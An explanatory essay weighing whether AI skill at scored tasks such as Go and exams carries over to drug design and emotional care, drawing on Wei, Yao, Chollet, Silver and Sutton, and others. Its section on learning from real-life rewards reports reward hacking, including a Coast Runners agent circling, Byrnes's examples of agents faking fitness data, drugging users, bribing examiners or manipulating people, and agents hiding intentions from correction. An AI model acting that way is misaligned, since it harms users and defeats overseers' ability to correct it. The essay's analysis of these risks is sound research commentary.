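# Does AI skill at human-defined tasks generalise to drug design and emotional care?

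## The question, and the ideas needed to answer it

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now outplay the strongest people at many games and outscore most people on many exams. IBM's program Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a champion of the board game Go, in 2016. Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018) still described the video game StarCraft II as beyond AI's abilities. Silver and Sutton's *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) listed it, along with poker, backgammon and Dota 2, among the games at which machines had equalled or exceeded human players. By then AI systems were also passing bar exams and winning medals in olympiad mathematics.

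All of these are human-defined tasks, because people set the goal, the rules or the scoring. It is harder to say whether success at them gives good reason to expect success at drug design and emotional care. Drug design is the search for a molecule that will treat a disease without doing undue harm. Emotional care is the listening, comfort and support that a distressed or lonely person gets from a friend, nurse, therapist or, more recently, a chatbot.

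### The argument

The optimistic case fits in three lines.

1. AI systems learn to beat people at tasks that people define.
2. Drug design and emotional care are tasks that people define.
3. So AI systems will come to beat people at drug design and emotional care.

The three lines combine ideas that different authors state separately, usually with more caution. *The Second Half*, a 2025 essay by the AI researcher Shunyu Yao, describes how the field turned things people already do, such as translation or chess, into benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with known right answers that anyone can use to score a system. Yao thinks that one general method now beats new benchmarks about as fast as people can write them. His colleague Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, goes further and predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to check.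 Silver and Sutton extend this hope to health and science, imagining an assistant that learns from months of a user's sleep and exercise data, and an agent that looks for new materials.

Wei's version requires that the task be easy to check, a condition the three lines lack. This matters because the argument needs AI to win at human-defined tasks in general, but the evidence is a run of past wins. Those wins support a forecast only as far as the next task resembles the tasks already won. Wei says that virtually all the popular benchmarks of the past ten years were easy to check, and that a test without this property would struggle to become popular. So researchers have unintentionally picked their sample of tasks for a property that drug design and emotional care may lack.

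### How a system learns to win

Many of the wins came from reinforcement learning (RL), a training method that has a system try actions and then adjusts it to repeat those that earn reward.

A language model is a program that has learned from a vast body of text to continue a passage word by word. Because it picks its words partly by chance, eight tries at the same algebra problem produce eight different attempts. A checking program compares each final answer with the answer key and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. If three attempts pass, the average reward is 3/8, or 0.375. A common training rule, which *Structure Over Scale* (2026) sets out, subtracts this average from each attempt's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, here about 0.48. Each success then scores about +1.29 and each failure about −0.77. The procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to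 make the three successful attempts more likely and the five failures less likely, each in proportion to its score. It then repeats these steps on many thousands of other problems.

Nobody shows the model how to do algebra during this process. If only one attempt in eight had passed, its figure would have been about +2.65, so the method reinforces a rare success more strongly than a common one. If all eight had passed or all eight had failed, every attempt would have equalled the average, every figure would have been zero, and the model would have learned nothing from the problem. The method therefore needs problems that the model sometimes gets right, and a check that is practical to run on every attempt.

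The check can be quite crude. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a few text patterns picked out the letter the model had chosen on multiple-choice science questions, and the reward depended on whether it matched the right one. The check also does not need to cover the working. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) defines the reward by the final answer alone, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a sound derivation, although the paper's thesis is that such training still favours correct reasoning. Researchers call a reward from an automatic check a verifiable reward. Where no such check exists, they can train a second model, called a reward model, on human judgements to do the scoring.

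Games also allow self-play, in which a system trains against a close copy of itself. The opponent is therefore always about as strong as the system and can use any new tactic as soon as the system finds it. The rules determine the reward (+1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss in DeepMind's chess and Go program AlphaZero), and the system can generate as many practice games as it needs. AlphaGo Zero, a forerunner of AlphaZero, started with the rules of Go and random moves. After training, it won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol.

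Quanta Magazine also quoted Chelsea Finn, then a doctoral student in robotics at Berkeley, who cautioned that all of these results came from settings a computer can simulate perfectly. A simulated Go board is as good as a real one, but nobody can simulate a patient that well.

### Three meanings of "generalise"

The argument moves from tasks at which AI has succeeded to tasks at which it has not, so it depends heavily on what carries over between them. People who say that AI "generalises" may mean any of three things.

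People who say that AI skill generalises may mean skill transfer, in which a trained system does well at a task it never trained on. Richard Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles* gives the example of GPT-2, an early language model that learned to predict the next word and then set records on many other language tasks with no special training for them. If they mean this, the argument predicts that a model which excels at mathematics and code will also be good at choosing drug molecules and comforting bereaved people. Anyone who wanted to know whether the skill had transferred would still need a way to score the new work, though part of this bold claim's appeal is that it seems not to need one.

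AlphaZero is an example of recipe transfer, in which a training method that worked on one task succeeds again when someone trains a new system on another. DeepMind used one method for Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi, but it trained the program separately for each game, and the trained Go player could not play chess. Ngo compares recipe transfer to electricity, a powerful and general technology that engineers still have to fit to each use. In this sense of "generalise", the argument becomes a forecast about what will happen if people train systems on drug design and emotional care. For the method to succeed there, the new task must provide a reward on each of a great many attempts, as Go did, and a task defined by people does not necessarily do so.

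The two meanings can overlap. Yao recalls that in 2019 he trained a language model on text adventure games. It took millions of steps to improve at a single game, and the skill did not carry over to new ones. He thinks the model lacked the ability to reason in words, which lets a model draw on everything it has learned from text. The recipe he now credits with solving many different tasks therefore includes a skill that transfers, general knowledge of language. Ngo also treats the distinction as a matter of degree.

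A third meaning concerns speed of learning. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, or roughly how little experience a system needs to become good at a new task. He criticises game-playing records as a measure because developers can produce skill by supplying enough training data or built-in knowledge. When a person plays chess well, we can infer that she learns well in general, because she had to learn chess with the same mind she uses for everything else. We can't infer this about a program that reached its level another way. For example, AlphaProof, DeepMind's mathematics system, started with around a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated a hundred million more while practising. Chollet adds that a fair test should be new to the developers as well as to the system, because otherwise the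 system's success may come from the developers' foresight.

Drug design and emotional care produce few outcomes to learn from, but this would not be an obstacle for AI systems that could learn quickly enough. A win that took an enormous amount of practice is poor evidence that they can. Chollet's own tests may not settle the matter either, because they consist of abstract visual puzzles. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that they risk measuring aptitude for that class of puzzle instead of general intelligence.

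The argument can go wrong by confusing two meanings of "generalise", which can mean that a training method works on new tasks or that a trained model's skill carries over to them. AlphaZero's wins are strong evidence that one training method can work for several board games, but almost no evidence that a chatbot that has mastered mathematics will know what to say to a widower.

### Who marks the result?

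"Human-defined" is also ambiguous. People can define a task by choosing its goal or by writing the rule that decides who has succeeded. In Go they did both. When a game ends, the rules immediately determine the winner, and no discovery about the world could change the result. A contest is a task with a fixed rule of this kind for deciding who has won or how well someone has done.

In drug design, people choose only the goal. An essay from the American Academy of Arts & Sciences divides the work into finding the right target in the body, developing the right therapy for that target, and giving it to well-described patients with clear measures of benefit. People can choose the measures but not how patients' bodies will respond, which they learn years later and at great cost. Wei gives an everyday example of the same difficulty. Anyone can quickly propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but it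 would take years to learn whether the diet is good for people.

While they wait, drug developers work with proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for the thing that matters, such as how tightly a molecule grips its target in a test tube. An article in the Timmerman Report, a biotechnology publication, observes that much AI work clusters in the early stages of drug discovery, where data are plentiful, and that researchers often understand poorly how the proxy relates to the outcome in patients. But people have already turned parts of the problem into something like a contest. Players of the online game Foldit, for example, have folded proteins for points since 2008. The American Academy essay says AI models such as AlphaFold have solved the prediction of protein structures, and it credits AI with rapid progress in developing therapies and matching them to patients. If people can break a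 field into contests piece by piece, the optimist's case is stronger than the wait for clinical results would suggest.

In emotional care, it is hard even to say who the judge is. The nearest candidate is the person receiving the care, who can say at once whether a conversation made her feel better. But her rating is also only a proxy for whether the care met her needs. A need is something a person would be harmed by lacking, whether or not she asks for it or a score records it. She may give top marks to a companion who agrees with everything she says, encourages her to put off seeing a doctor and leaves her with less time for her friends. Philosophers dispute where needs end and wants begin, but care can be rated highly without meeting a need wherever that line falls.

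A rating is likely to become a worse measure of what it stands for once a system trains on it, an instance of Goodhart's law. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, pointed out in 2024 that a reward model scores what human raters seem to like, which is a proxy and quite unlike winning a game. He added that a language model trained against it for too long learns to exploit the scorer. Microsoft's chatbot Tay is an earlier example. Its objective in 2016 was to engage people on Twitter, and the computer scientist Pedro Domingos told Quanta Magazine that racist insults turned out to be the best way to do it. Microsoft withdrew Tay within a day.

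Silver and Sutton's partial answer is to reward a health assistant for what happens to the user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity after it gives advice, rather than for an expert's approval of the advice. This is surely an improvement, since the expert may be wrong. But heart rate and step counts are still proxies for health. Silver and Sutton accept that a reward may need correcting, and propose using feedback from the user to correct it. It is less obvious which signals to collect for a grieving person.

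Wei's conditions for a task that is easy to train on give a rough way to compare the cases. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the check tracks quality closely, and solutions can be ranked by how good they are. Go does well on nearly all of these, as does predicting a protein's shape once laboratories have measured enough real ones. People can broadly agree on whether a drug helps patients, but checking is slow and expensive. Judging whether a lonely man is better off a year after he began confiding in a chatbot does badly on almost all of the conditions.

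### Where the views part

One disagreement is over whether skills transfer. People who think chemists and counsellors rely mostly on reasoning in words will expect a strong general model to learn both jobs with little help. Those who suspect, as Chollet does, that developers build skill one task at a time will expect very little to carry over.

People also disagree about whether AI can be trained on tasks whose results nobody can check quickly. Silver and Sutton think the world offers plenty of signals to learn from. Wei expects a "jagged edge", with AI much stronger at tasks that are easy to check. A system could be trained on the cases people can check and then trusted on the cases they can't. *What does it mean for correct operation to rely on transfer learning*, a post on AI safety, agrees with another researcher who doubts that learning systems will generalise reliably where it is impossible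 to tell whether they are doing so correctly.

Another question is whether a high score on a task means that the need behind it has been met. Chollet thinks performance on a task is the right measure of success only when the task, exactly as specified, is all we wanted. This is true of Go. Yao is far more impressed than Chollet by what current methods can do, but he noted in 2025 that AI had beaten champions and most exam-takers while the economy had barely changed. He attributed this to basic differences between tests and real work. A typical test gives the system a task and waits for the answer, whereas a customer service worker has to deal with the customer throughout the conversation.

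## The case that learning to win carries over to other tasks

The optimistic case has two versions, and many people hold both. The recipe version is that developers can train a system to do anything they can score, so they should be able to train systems for drug design and emotional care once someone finds a way to score those tasks. The breadth version is that a system trained on enough different scored tasks gains general skill that it can apply to work nobody knows how to score. The recipe version has a longer history and more evidence.

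### Whatever people can score, they can train on

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, has long treated games as a training ground for methods he meant to use elsewhere. Some of his colleagues made a much more ambitious claim in *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh et al., 2021), which proposes that intelligence and its associated abilities all serve the single goal of maximising reward. One of the paper's examples is a squirrel whose brain works only to keep hunger down. To do this well in a real wood, the squirrel has to tell good nuts from bad, handle them, choose where to bury them, remember the places, and bluff other squirrels that might steal them. It would not need separate training in memory or deception, because keeping hunger down in the wood already requires both.

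Silver and colleagues think that an AI system also develops abilities it isn't directly rewarded for, as by-products of pursuing another reward in a rich enough setting. This is a stronger claim than the undisputed one that a system can be rewarded for identifying objects if we want it to identify them. They even think the choice of reward may not matter much. For example, an agent that earned +1 for every round pebble it collected would have to recognise and carry pebbles, but to do really well it might also have to understand tides, use vehicles, persuade people to help, and perhaps set up a pebble-collecting company.

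Proponents' best evidence is Go. Earlier researchers had set separate objectives for openings, shape, tactics and endgames, then struggled to combine them. AlphaZero learned only from the result of the game, and its play combined all of these parts. It also balanced territory against influence, which nobody had formalised satisfactorily. Someone convinced by this would expect a system rewarded for successful medicines to learn whatever chemistry it needed, and a system rewarded for people's wellbeing to learn how to listen.

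Silver and colleagues use "reward" very broadly. At each step the agent receives an observation, chooses an action based on everything it has observed so far, and gets a number that measures its progress. It tries to maximise some total of those numbers. The numbers can come from a rulebook or from people, who might click, give a thumbs-up, fill in a questionnaire weeks later or just make a remark. Silver and colleagues think this lets developers pursue goals as fuzzy as "I'll know it when I see it", so the vagueness of emotional care is not an obstacle in principle.

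How to add up the rewards is also a choice. One common way is to multiply later rewards by a fixed factor below 1 for each step of delay, but the theory does not determine which factor to use. Imagine a companion chatbot that takes one step a day, with a factor of 0.99. A reward of 1 for finding the user better off in a year's time is worth 0.99 to the power of 365, or about 0.026, today. The chatbot would do better to give that up for a pleasant conversation this evening worth 0.03. With a factor of 0.999, the same reward is worth about 0.69 today, and the chatbot should wait for it.

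Silver and colleagues acknowledge that much of this is conjecture. They don't guarantee how much experience an agent would need, and they accept that learning could fail in specially constructed settings. They describe their examples (board games, Atari games and a robot learning to grip objects) as far narrower than the world an animal lives in. They also argue that an agent facing a very long stream of experience cannot learn without feedback along the way. A system that found out only after ten years whether its drug had worked would face nearly the same problem.

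Like other animals, the squirrel is also born with knowledge that evolution has supplied. An animal cannot learn everything it needs to know from its own experience, since a newborn gazelle may have to run from a lion straight away. Designers have to supply such inborn knowledge to machines, and for a long time they supplied very little.

Yao thinks a lack of prior knowledge was the main thing holding back reinforcement learning (RL). In *The Second Half* he divides RL into the algorithm that does the learning, the environment it learns in, and the priors, meaning whatever the system knows at the start. Researchers concentrated on algorithms. OpenAI then put great effort into environments, first with a collection of games called Gym and later with projects that tried to turn the internet into something like a game. This produced a strong Dota player and a dexterous robot hand, but it never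 came close to producing an agent that could use a computer, and agents that worked in one domain didn't work in others. Yao thinks they lacked the common sense that a language model absorbs from text.

Text alone was not enough, as Yao's 2019 text-game agent had shown. The system also had to reason in words before acting, with each thought treated as an action in its own right. Under classical RL theory, this should make performance worse. Yao compares the problem to choosing between two boxes, one holding a million dollars and the other empty. A random choice earns $500,000 on average, but adding infinitely many empty boxes reduces that average to zero. Thoughts are like the empty boxes because there are infinitely many of them and none changes the world directly. Yao suggests that a model that has met such boxes in all kinds of situations has already learned which ones will help it find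 the money. He offers this as an intuition and apologises for not making full sense of the effect.

According to Yao, the result is one recipe that can tackle software engineering, olympiad mathematics, control of a mouse and keyboard, long answers to questions, and creative writing. Creative writing is the surprising item because there are no fixed rules for scoring a story. Yao also says that a researcher's specialised method might improve results on a task by 5%, while the next general model might improve them by 30% without targeting that task. He uses these figures to illustrate an impression and cites no measurements for them.

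If the recipe beats any test people write, the hard part is writing the right test. Yao concludes that AI's "second half" will be more about defining problems than solving them. He thinks existing tests have basic flaws. For instance, they treat every problem as separate, whereas a Google engineer gets better at fixing a body of code as she comes to know it. A test of emotional care that followed his advice would presumably have a system talk with the same person for months and remember what she had told it. Yao would expect the recipe, perhaps with some additions, to do well on that test too.

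### Making a task easier to check

Wei's rule predicts which tasks AI will master first, since he thinks the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to the ease of checking the result. He reasons that people who can check solutions automatically can build a reinforcement learning environment, where the system gets a clear signal from each of a huge number of attempts. He thinks quick repetition is also why progress has been much faster in the digital world than in the physical one.

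Drug design and emotional care may be hard to check, but Wei would answer that people can make a task easier to check by doing some work beforehand. Checking a program by reading it is tedious, but once someone has written good tests, a computer can check many programs quickly. Similarly, a laboratory might spend years finding a quick measurement that reliably predicts whether a drug will help, then train an AI against it for as long as it liked. Wei allows that preparation sometimes helps only a little. If the task is to name a Dutch footballer, a list of the famous ones makes checking easier, but many answers will still take some work to check.

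AlphaEvolve, a Google system that Wei describes as very clever guess-and-check, works on problems whose answers are easy to check, such as finding the smallest hexagon that will hold eleven hexagons of side one. Researchers usually worry about whether a system can handle problems it did not train on, but here they care only about the unsolved problem, so the system can train on it directly. It doesn't matter if the system learns nothing it could use elsewhere. If chemists could check a candidate drug as quickly and surely as a packing of hexagons, they could let the system search and keep the best candidate it found, and would hardly need to ask whether its skill generalises. Wei believes that within a few years AI will solve any solvable problem that meets his five conditions.

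Karpathy reached a similar view in 2025. He argued that ordinary programs automate what a programmer can specify, while neural networks automate what people can verify. For a system to practise a task, he said, people must be able to start a fresh attempt, run a great many attempts, and reward each one automatically. Fresh attempts are especially hard to arrange in medicine and care. A chess program can take back a move and try another, but a doctor cannot return a patient to last Monday and try a different drug. A chatbot that has said something hurtful to a widower cannot have the same conversation with him again from the start.

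Karpathy's examples of checkable tasks include mathematics, code and the amount of time people spend watching videos. A company can measure viewing time exactly and train a system to increase it, whether or not viewers are glad they watched. So a task can meet Karpathy's conditions and still have little to do with what people need.

Karpathy saw two weaker options for tasks whose results can't be checked. Developers can have a system imitate people, or hope that skill carries over from the tasks it practised. He seems to have remained cautious about the second option. The blog post *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, an account of a talk he gave in 2026, quotes him as saying that users "fly" when their task draws on abilities that were part of a model's RL, and that they struggle when it lies outside the training data. The post's writer still takes him to believe that AI will eventually automate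 everything, and that how easily tasks can be checked mainly determines the order. If that is right, AI will automate drug design and emotional care too, but later than most tasks.

A commenter on an online forum made an older version of the argument, that AI masters tasks a whole class at a time. Strategy games come first because a computer can work out exactly what follows from each move and reliably score how good any position is for winning. The commenter expected robots to master most industrial and manual labour next, since software can simulate rigid objects reasonably well. Scoring is harder there, because a self-driving car may reach its destination but do more damage to its own parts than the trip was worth, and a score based only on arrival would not reflect that damage. But the commenter thought that once a general method could solve part of a class, the rest would follow fairly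 quickly.

The commenter declined to forecast when AI would master tasks that involve people, conceding that nobody can simulate a human being the way engineers simulate rigid bodies. Those tasks include emotional care and the part of drug design that depends on what happens in a patient's body.

### Taking rewards from real life

Silver and Sutton would have agents learn from the world itself instead of a simulator. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* lists many signals that could serve as rewards, including profit, exam results, energy use, likes, hunger and pleasure. A user would state a goal, and a neural network would turn it into a score. "Help me learn Spanish" might become the user's marks in Spanish exams, and "improve my fitness" might become a combination of heart rate, sleep and steps.

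The design has two loops. In the inner loop, the agent learns over many actions to raise a score. In the outer loop, the user occasionally reports how satisfied she is, and the network adjusts how the score is calculated. If she complains of exhaustion, for example, it might give more weight to sleep and less to steps. Silver and Sutton hope that a small amount of human feedback can guide a large amount of learning in this way. Their plan also addresses part of the forum commenter's problem, since an agent that learns from a real person does not need a simulated one. But the agent would still have only one user to learn from, and it could not reset her and try again.

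Steven Byrnes, who researches how to give RL agents acceptable motives, accepts most of their forecast but rejects this plan. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he argues that future AI may well consist of agents that learn from experience, but that Silver and Sutton have not worked out what to reward them for. His main worry is reward hacking, in which an agent earns the reward without doing what its designers wanted. For example, an AI system playing the boat-racing game Coast Runners got a high score by going round in circles and never finished the course.

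Byrnes describes how agents could exploit the rewards in Silver and Sutton's own examples. An agent rewarded for the steps on a fitness tracker could take the tracker and attach it to a paint shaker. If the reward depends on hours of sleep, it could drug the owner. An agent with five years to raise someone's Spanish marks could steal money to pay for tutors, or bribe the examiner. These cases are deliberately extreme and assume a very powerful and cunning agent, but milder versions would not. For example, a fitness assistant could discover that people report being happier with it when their targets are easy, and set easy targets.

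Byrnes also describes how things can go wrong even when the reward is correct. An agent that plans ahead uses its own learned estimate of what is good, which can differ from the reward in unfamiliar situations. He compares this to people refusing an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted, even though their brains would reward them for taking it. We admire this in people, but a programmer who wrote the reward and expected the agent to follow it would have less reason to want it.

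Developers usually deal with such problems by watching the agent, switching it off, adjusting the reward or training environment, and trying again. Byrnes thinks this will work for quite a while, and that companies will meanwhile produce impressive demonstrations and large profits. He expects this approach to fail once an agent can plan well enough to foresee the correction and hide its intentions.

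Silver had already given part of an answer on DeepMind's podcast. He said that an agent whose overall goal was human wellbeing, and which could read people's signals of distress and happiness, would notice when its behaviour upset them and change it, though getting this right would take an enormous amount of research. Byrnes replies that the agent could exploit these signals too, by forcing or manipulating people into giving better ones. He also doesn't think the outer loop helps. Even if it can choose among all the scores made by weighting a hundred different measurements, it can't choose a safe one if they would all lead a powerful agent to behave badly.

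One reader suggested in reply that developers may have to solve reward hacking anyway to build extremely capable systems, in which case dangerously capable systems would come with a solution. Byrnes answered that he expected companies to correct the cheating seen in the models of the time by ordinary means, but that he, like Silver and Sutton, had in mind future systems in which RL plays a far larger part. Success with those models would not tell us much about such future systems, so the reader's suggestion remains open.

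Byrnes's objection depends on agents becoming very skilful, and is about whether anyone can state a human need as a reward. He exempts the language models of 2025 from the worst of it, because he thinks they mostly get their behaviour from the human text they learned to predict. He considers shortening the horizon, for example by rewarding an assistant only for the user's fitness over the next hour. This would give it little reason to scheme, but would also give up the long-term planning that was one of the proposal's main attractions. Someone designing a chatbot for the bereaved would face the same choice, and a chatbot rewarded only for the next hour may not be good company for someone in mourning.

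### Enough different tasks

In the breadth version, a developer who wanted a good counsellor would train a system on an enormous variety of other things and then ask it to be a good counsellor, so nobody would have to write a reward for grief. The precedent is language systems, which gained abilities that nobody had trained for individually by training on a vast range of text. The blog post *Just Ask for Generalization* (2021) argues that large amounts of diverse data matter more to generalisation than clever assumptions built into the model, and that it may be easier to get what you want by generalising to it than by optimising for it directly.

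Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI, hopes that RL on enough varied scored tasks will produce systems that adapt quickly to work they have never practised. Its 2025 essay calls this a coming "GPT-3 moment", after the 2020 language model that could attempt a new task after seeing a few examples in its instructions, where earlier models had usually needed further training on that task. An important difference is that GPT-3's developers didn't have to design the variety in their training text, because the internet already contained people consoling one another and arguing about medicines. Somebody has to build each scored task, and the easiest ones to build are those that are easy to score.

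*AI 2027*, a widely read forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, states the breadth version of the argument most plainly. It says that once AI can do long, difficult tasks with clear external feedback, "it doesn't seem that hard to generalize to more vague tasks", because a long task contains many smaller ones that probably use the same skills. For example, an agent trained for months on large software projects must keep track of what people asked for, notice when requests conflict, look for the cause of a failure and decide what to try next. A chemist running a drug programme does all of these things, and a good nurse does several of them.

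This is probably the most persuasive argument for the breadth version, but it doesn't address who chooses the smaller tasks and combines them. A chemist who does each task well may still spend six years on the wrong target in the body. In software, she would have found the mistake much sooner through a failed test.

*AI 2027* presents the step to vague tasks as an intuition, and since December 2025 it has carried a notice that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement and is highly uncertain. Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, has put the chance that current methods peter out within a few years at perhaps 30% or 40%, although he expects the industry's money and research to find a way past the obstacles within about a decade. One critic of the forecast asks what the reward signal for a vague task would be, and how good AlphaGo would have to get at Go before anyone expected it to bake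 a croissant. The comparison with AlphaGo is a little unfair, since AlphaGo trained on one game and the breadth version of the argument is about systems that train on thousands of tasks. The question about the reward signal is a stronger objection. An advocate can answer that a vague task needs no signal if the skill has already carried over, but this assumes that skill does carry over, which is the point in dispute.

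Some strong believers in rewards also doubt that today's models generalise in this way. *Position: General Intelligence Requires Reward-Based Pretraining*, a 2025 conference paper, reports experiments in which language models had to solve algorithmic problems in obscure programming languages. Someone who understands an algorithm should be able to write it in an unfamiliar language after learning the rules. The researchers found that the models' reasoning stuck too closely to their training data and transferred poorly, and they suspect that the models have not separated reasoning from knowledge. They propose using rewards in pretraining, the early stage in which a language model ordinarily learns only to predict text. Since the models date from 2025 or earlier, the results are evidence that broad training had not produced general skill by then, but much weaker evidence that it could not do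 so.

### What each version takes for granted

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is about as optimistic about AI as anyone in the field. *How AI Learns Tasks It Can't Verify*, an article from the investment firm Wing, quotes his 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He was 90% sure of getting what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. He expected AI to handle coding from end to end in a year or two, barring some irreducible uncertainty. His one fundamental uncertainty, even over long periods, was about work that is hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, writing a novel or making a basic discovery like CRISPR, the gene-editing tool.

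Amodei described his doubt as a little bit of uncertainty, so he plainly expects the skill to carry over. But his doubt is about the kind of work the optimistic argument is meant to cover, since CRISPR is close to drug design and a novel is at least as hard to score as a conversation with someone in distress. Readers who are less confident than he is about AI in general have reason to be more doubtful that the skill will carry over.

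The recipe version depends on people being able to build a check that a system can use many thousands of times, and that still measures what they care about when the system is doing everything it can to score well. Wei's advice about preparing checks in advance gives some hope of this for drugs, but Byrnes's objection is a reason to doubt it for anything as hard to write down as a person's wellbeing. The breadth version needs no such check, but it depends on scored tasks teaching the skills that unscored tasks require, and on the system using those skills for a person's good when none of its rewards depended on doing so.

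## The case that skill at defined tasks stays within them

The breadth version of the optimistic argument assumes that a system gains general skill as it wins at many scored tasks. Critics accept that the wins are real, but think they mostly reflect how thoroughly developers prepared the system for each task. On this view, the wins reveal little about how well the system would do work it wasn't prepared for.

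### Buying skill

In 2019 Chollet put this case in its most general form, writing that developers can "buy" as much skill at a task as they like. A company that wants a program to win at one card game could write an expert's rules into it or have it play a hundred million hands. Either method might produce a champion, but it might be useless at a different card game.

Chollet traces the problem to two old ideas of intelligence, one as having many skills and the other as learning new skills easily. Psychologists make a similar distinction between crystallised and fluid intelligence. Chollet complains that AI researchers usually test for skills and then treat the results as evidence of intelligence. In his view, skill at a task demonstrates intelligence only if the task itself is to learn a broad range of other tasks.

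Some people in the field think this argument changes the standard for intelligence once a machine meets it. The writer Pamela McCorduck observed that whenever somebody got a computer to do something clever, critics said it wasn't really thinking. Chollet answers that the researchers who designed the chess program showed intelligence, and the program is a product of that intelligence.

In simplified form, Chollet's own measure, skill-acquisition efficiency, divides the difficulty of generalising beyond a system's built-in knowledge and experience by the sum of the two. Suppose two systems reach the same level at a new game whose difficulty is 60, in arbitrary units. Both began with 100 units of relevant knowledge, but one needed 900 units of practice and the other needed 100. The first scores 60/1,000, or 0.06, and the second scores 60/200, or 0.3, although an ordinary leaderboard would show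 them tied. Chollet's full formula averages over many tasks and lets the difficulty depend on what the system has already seen.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but questions whether the broad everyday notion reduces to it. Believers in the recipe version reply on practical grounds that a patient does not care whether the system that designed her medicine was intelligent. If developers can produce skill at Go by spending enough money, perhaps they can produce skill at drug design by spending more.

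Chollet's argument doesn't rule this out, but he gives a reason to worry that the money would buy only skill at the task being scored. Winning models on Kaggle, a machine-learning competition site, are often so specialised for the competition that nobody can use them on the real problem behind it. A drug company could similarly end up with a system that is very good at finding molecules that bind to a target in a test tube but little help in finding drugs that work in patients.

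### Ten thousand hours of practice

The language models of 2025 were much broader than AlphaGo, so it was less obvious that Chollet's complaint still applied to them. Ilya Sutskever, who worked at Google and OpenAI before founding the AI company SSI, thought that a version of it did. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he said that the models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He was puzzled that they did so well on hard tests while their economic effect lagged so far. He gave the example of asking a model to fix a bug in a program. The model introduces a second bug, and when the user points that out, it brings back the first.

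Sutskever suspected that the companies' training methods explained part of this. The companies have teams that only produce new RL environments, and these teams take ideas from the public tests because everyone wants the next model to do well on them, which Patel jokingly described as human researchers doing the real reward hacking.

Sutskever then compared two students. One wants to be the best competitive programmer, practises for 10,000 hours, memorises all the techniques, and becomes one of the best. The other finds programming contests fun, practises for perhaps 100 hours, and also does very well. He asked which would have the better career, and Patel picked the second. Sutskever thinks the models are like the first student but more extreme, because developers collect every contest problem ever set and then generate more.

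Sutskever's comparison is an analogy, and he offered no measurements to go with it. The 10,000 hours did the first student no harm, and she may be just as gifted as the second. We can't tell from her result, because anyone with reasonable ability might do well after so much practice. Similarly, a heavily drilled model's contest score is weak evidence of general ability, but it isn't evidence that the model lacks it. To show that the model lacks general ability, Sutskever needs other observations, such as the alternating bugs.

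Patel saw two ways to respond if winning contests doesn't make a model a tasteful programmer. Developers can add environments that reward taste, or they can look for a training method that lets models apply lessons from one environment in others. The first response is the recipe version again, and an environment that rewards taste is harder to build than one that rewards correct answers.

Sutskever was more interested in the second response, and pointed to how people learn. Evolution may have prepared us to see and move, which would help explain why a teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours. But mathematics and coding are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them. People still learn them from far less material than models need, so he concludes that people probably have a better method of learning.

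A learner driver can sense how badly she is doing without an examiner scoring each turn of the wheel, and a chess player who loses a piece knows at once that she has made a mistake. In reinforcement learning, a value function does something similar by estimating how well things are going before the final result is in. A good value function would be very useful in drug design, where the final result comes years later. Sutskever thinks a system can learn the same things without a value function, but more slowly. In a simulated board game, the system can make up for this by playing more games, but a drug company can't run a million more trials.

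Sutskever thinks the problem can be solved. He takes people's ability to learn this way as proof that machines could too, and he imagines a future system like a very bright 15-year-old who learns to be a programmer or a doctor on the job. He declined to discuss publicly his views on which principle was missing, so nobody outside his company can assess that part of his case.

### Games the system has not seen

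Julian Togelius, a computer scientist then at New York University, has worked on game-playing AI for many years. In a 2026 paper, he and his colleagues argued that AI's famous victories at games give a misleading picture of progress. They expect "almost certain failure" from a language model that faces an unfamiliar game, according to Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games*.

NYU's *Why AI Still Can't Beat a New Video Game* finds a weakness in each main approach to game-playing AI. RL agents become experts at exactly the scenarios they practised, and changing the colours or shifting objects on the screen can make them fail. Programs that plan ahead, as chess programs do, are more general but need a fast and accurate simulator, which most modern video games don't provide. Language models are trained on a vast amount of text but few sequences of game states and actions.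 When they do well at a famous game, they often rely on an elaborate custom harness, software that feeds the model inputs, stores its notes and carries out its actions. Their performance drops sharply without it.

One kind of RL agent may need four million keyboard inputs to finish a game, or about 37 hours of continuous play, while a person usually works out even quite new mechanics in under ten hours. Comparing hours understates the difference in practice, because the agent makes about thirty inputs a second.

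Togelius and colleagues propose testing whether a system can play and win the top 100 games on Steam or the iOS App Store, with no earlier training on any of them, in about the time a person would take. *AI GameStore* (2026) describes a similar test using 100 games that resemble titles in the App Store and Steam charts. The best of seven leading models scored less than 10% of the human average on most of the games.

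They also explain the models' success at programming, which believers in the breadth version often cite as evidence of general skill. They argue that coding is itself a kind of game, with clear rules, well-defined goals and quick feedback from testing. Developers have trained models on it very heavily, so on this account a model's brilliance at coding is like AlphaGo's at Go, a skill at one game. A defender of the breadth version could answer that coding is an unusually broad game, since it includes writing other games. In the NYU interview *Why Are Large Language Models so Terrible at Video Games?*, Togelius discussed the paradox that models could write a playable game from one prompt but could not play one.

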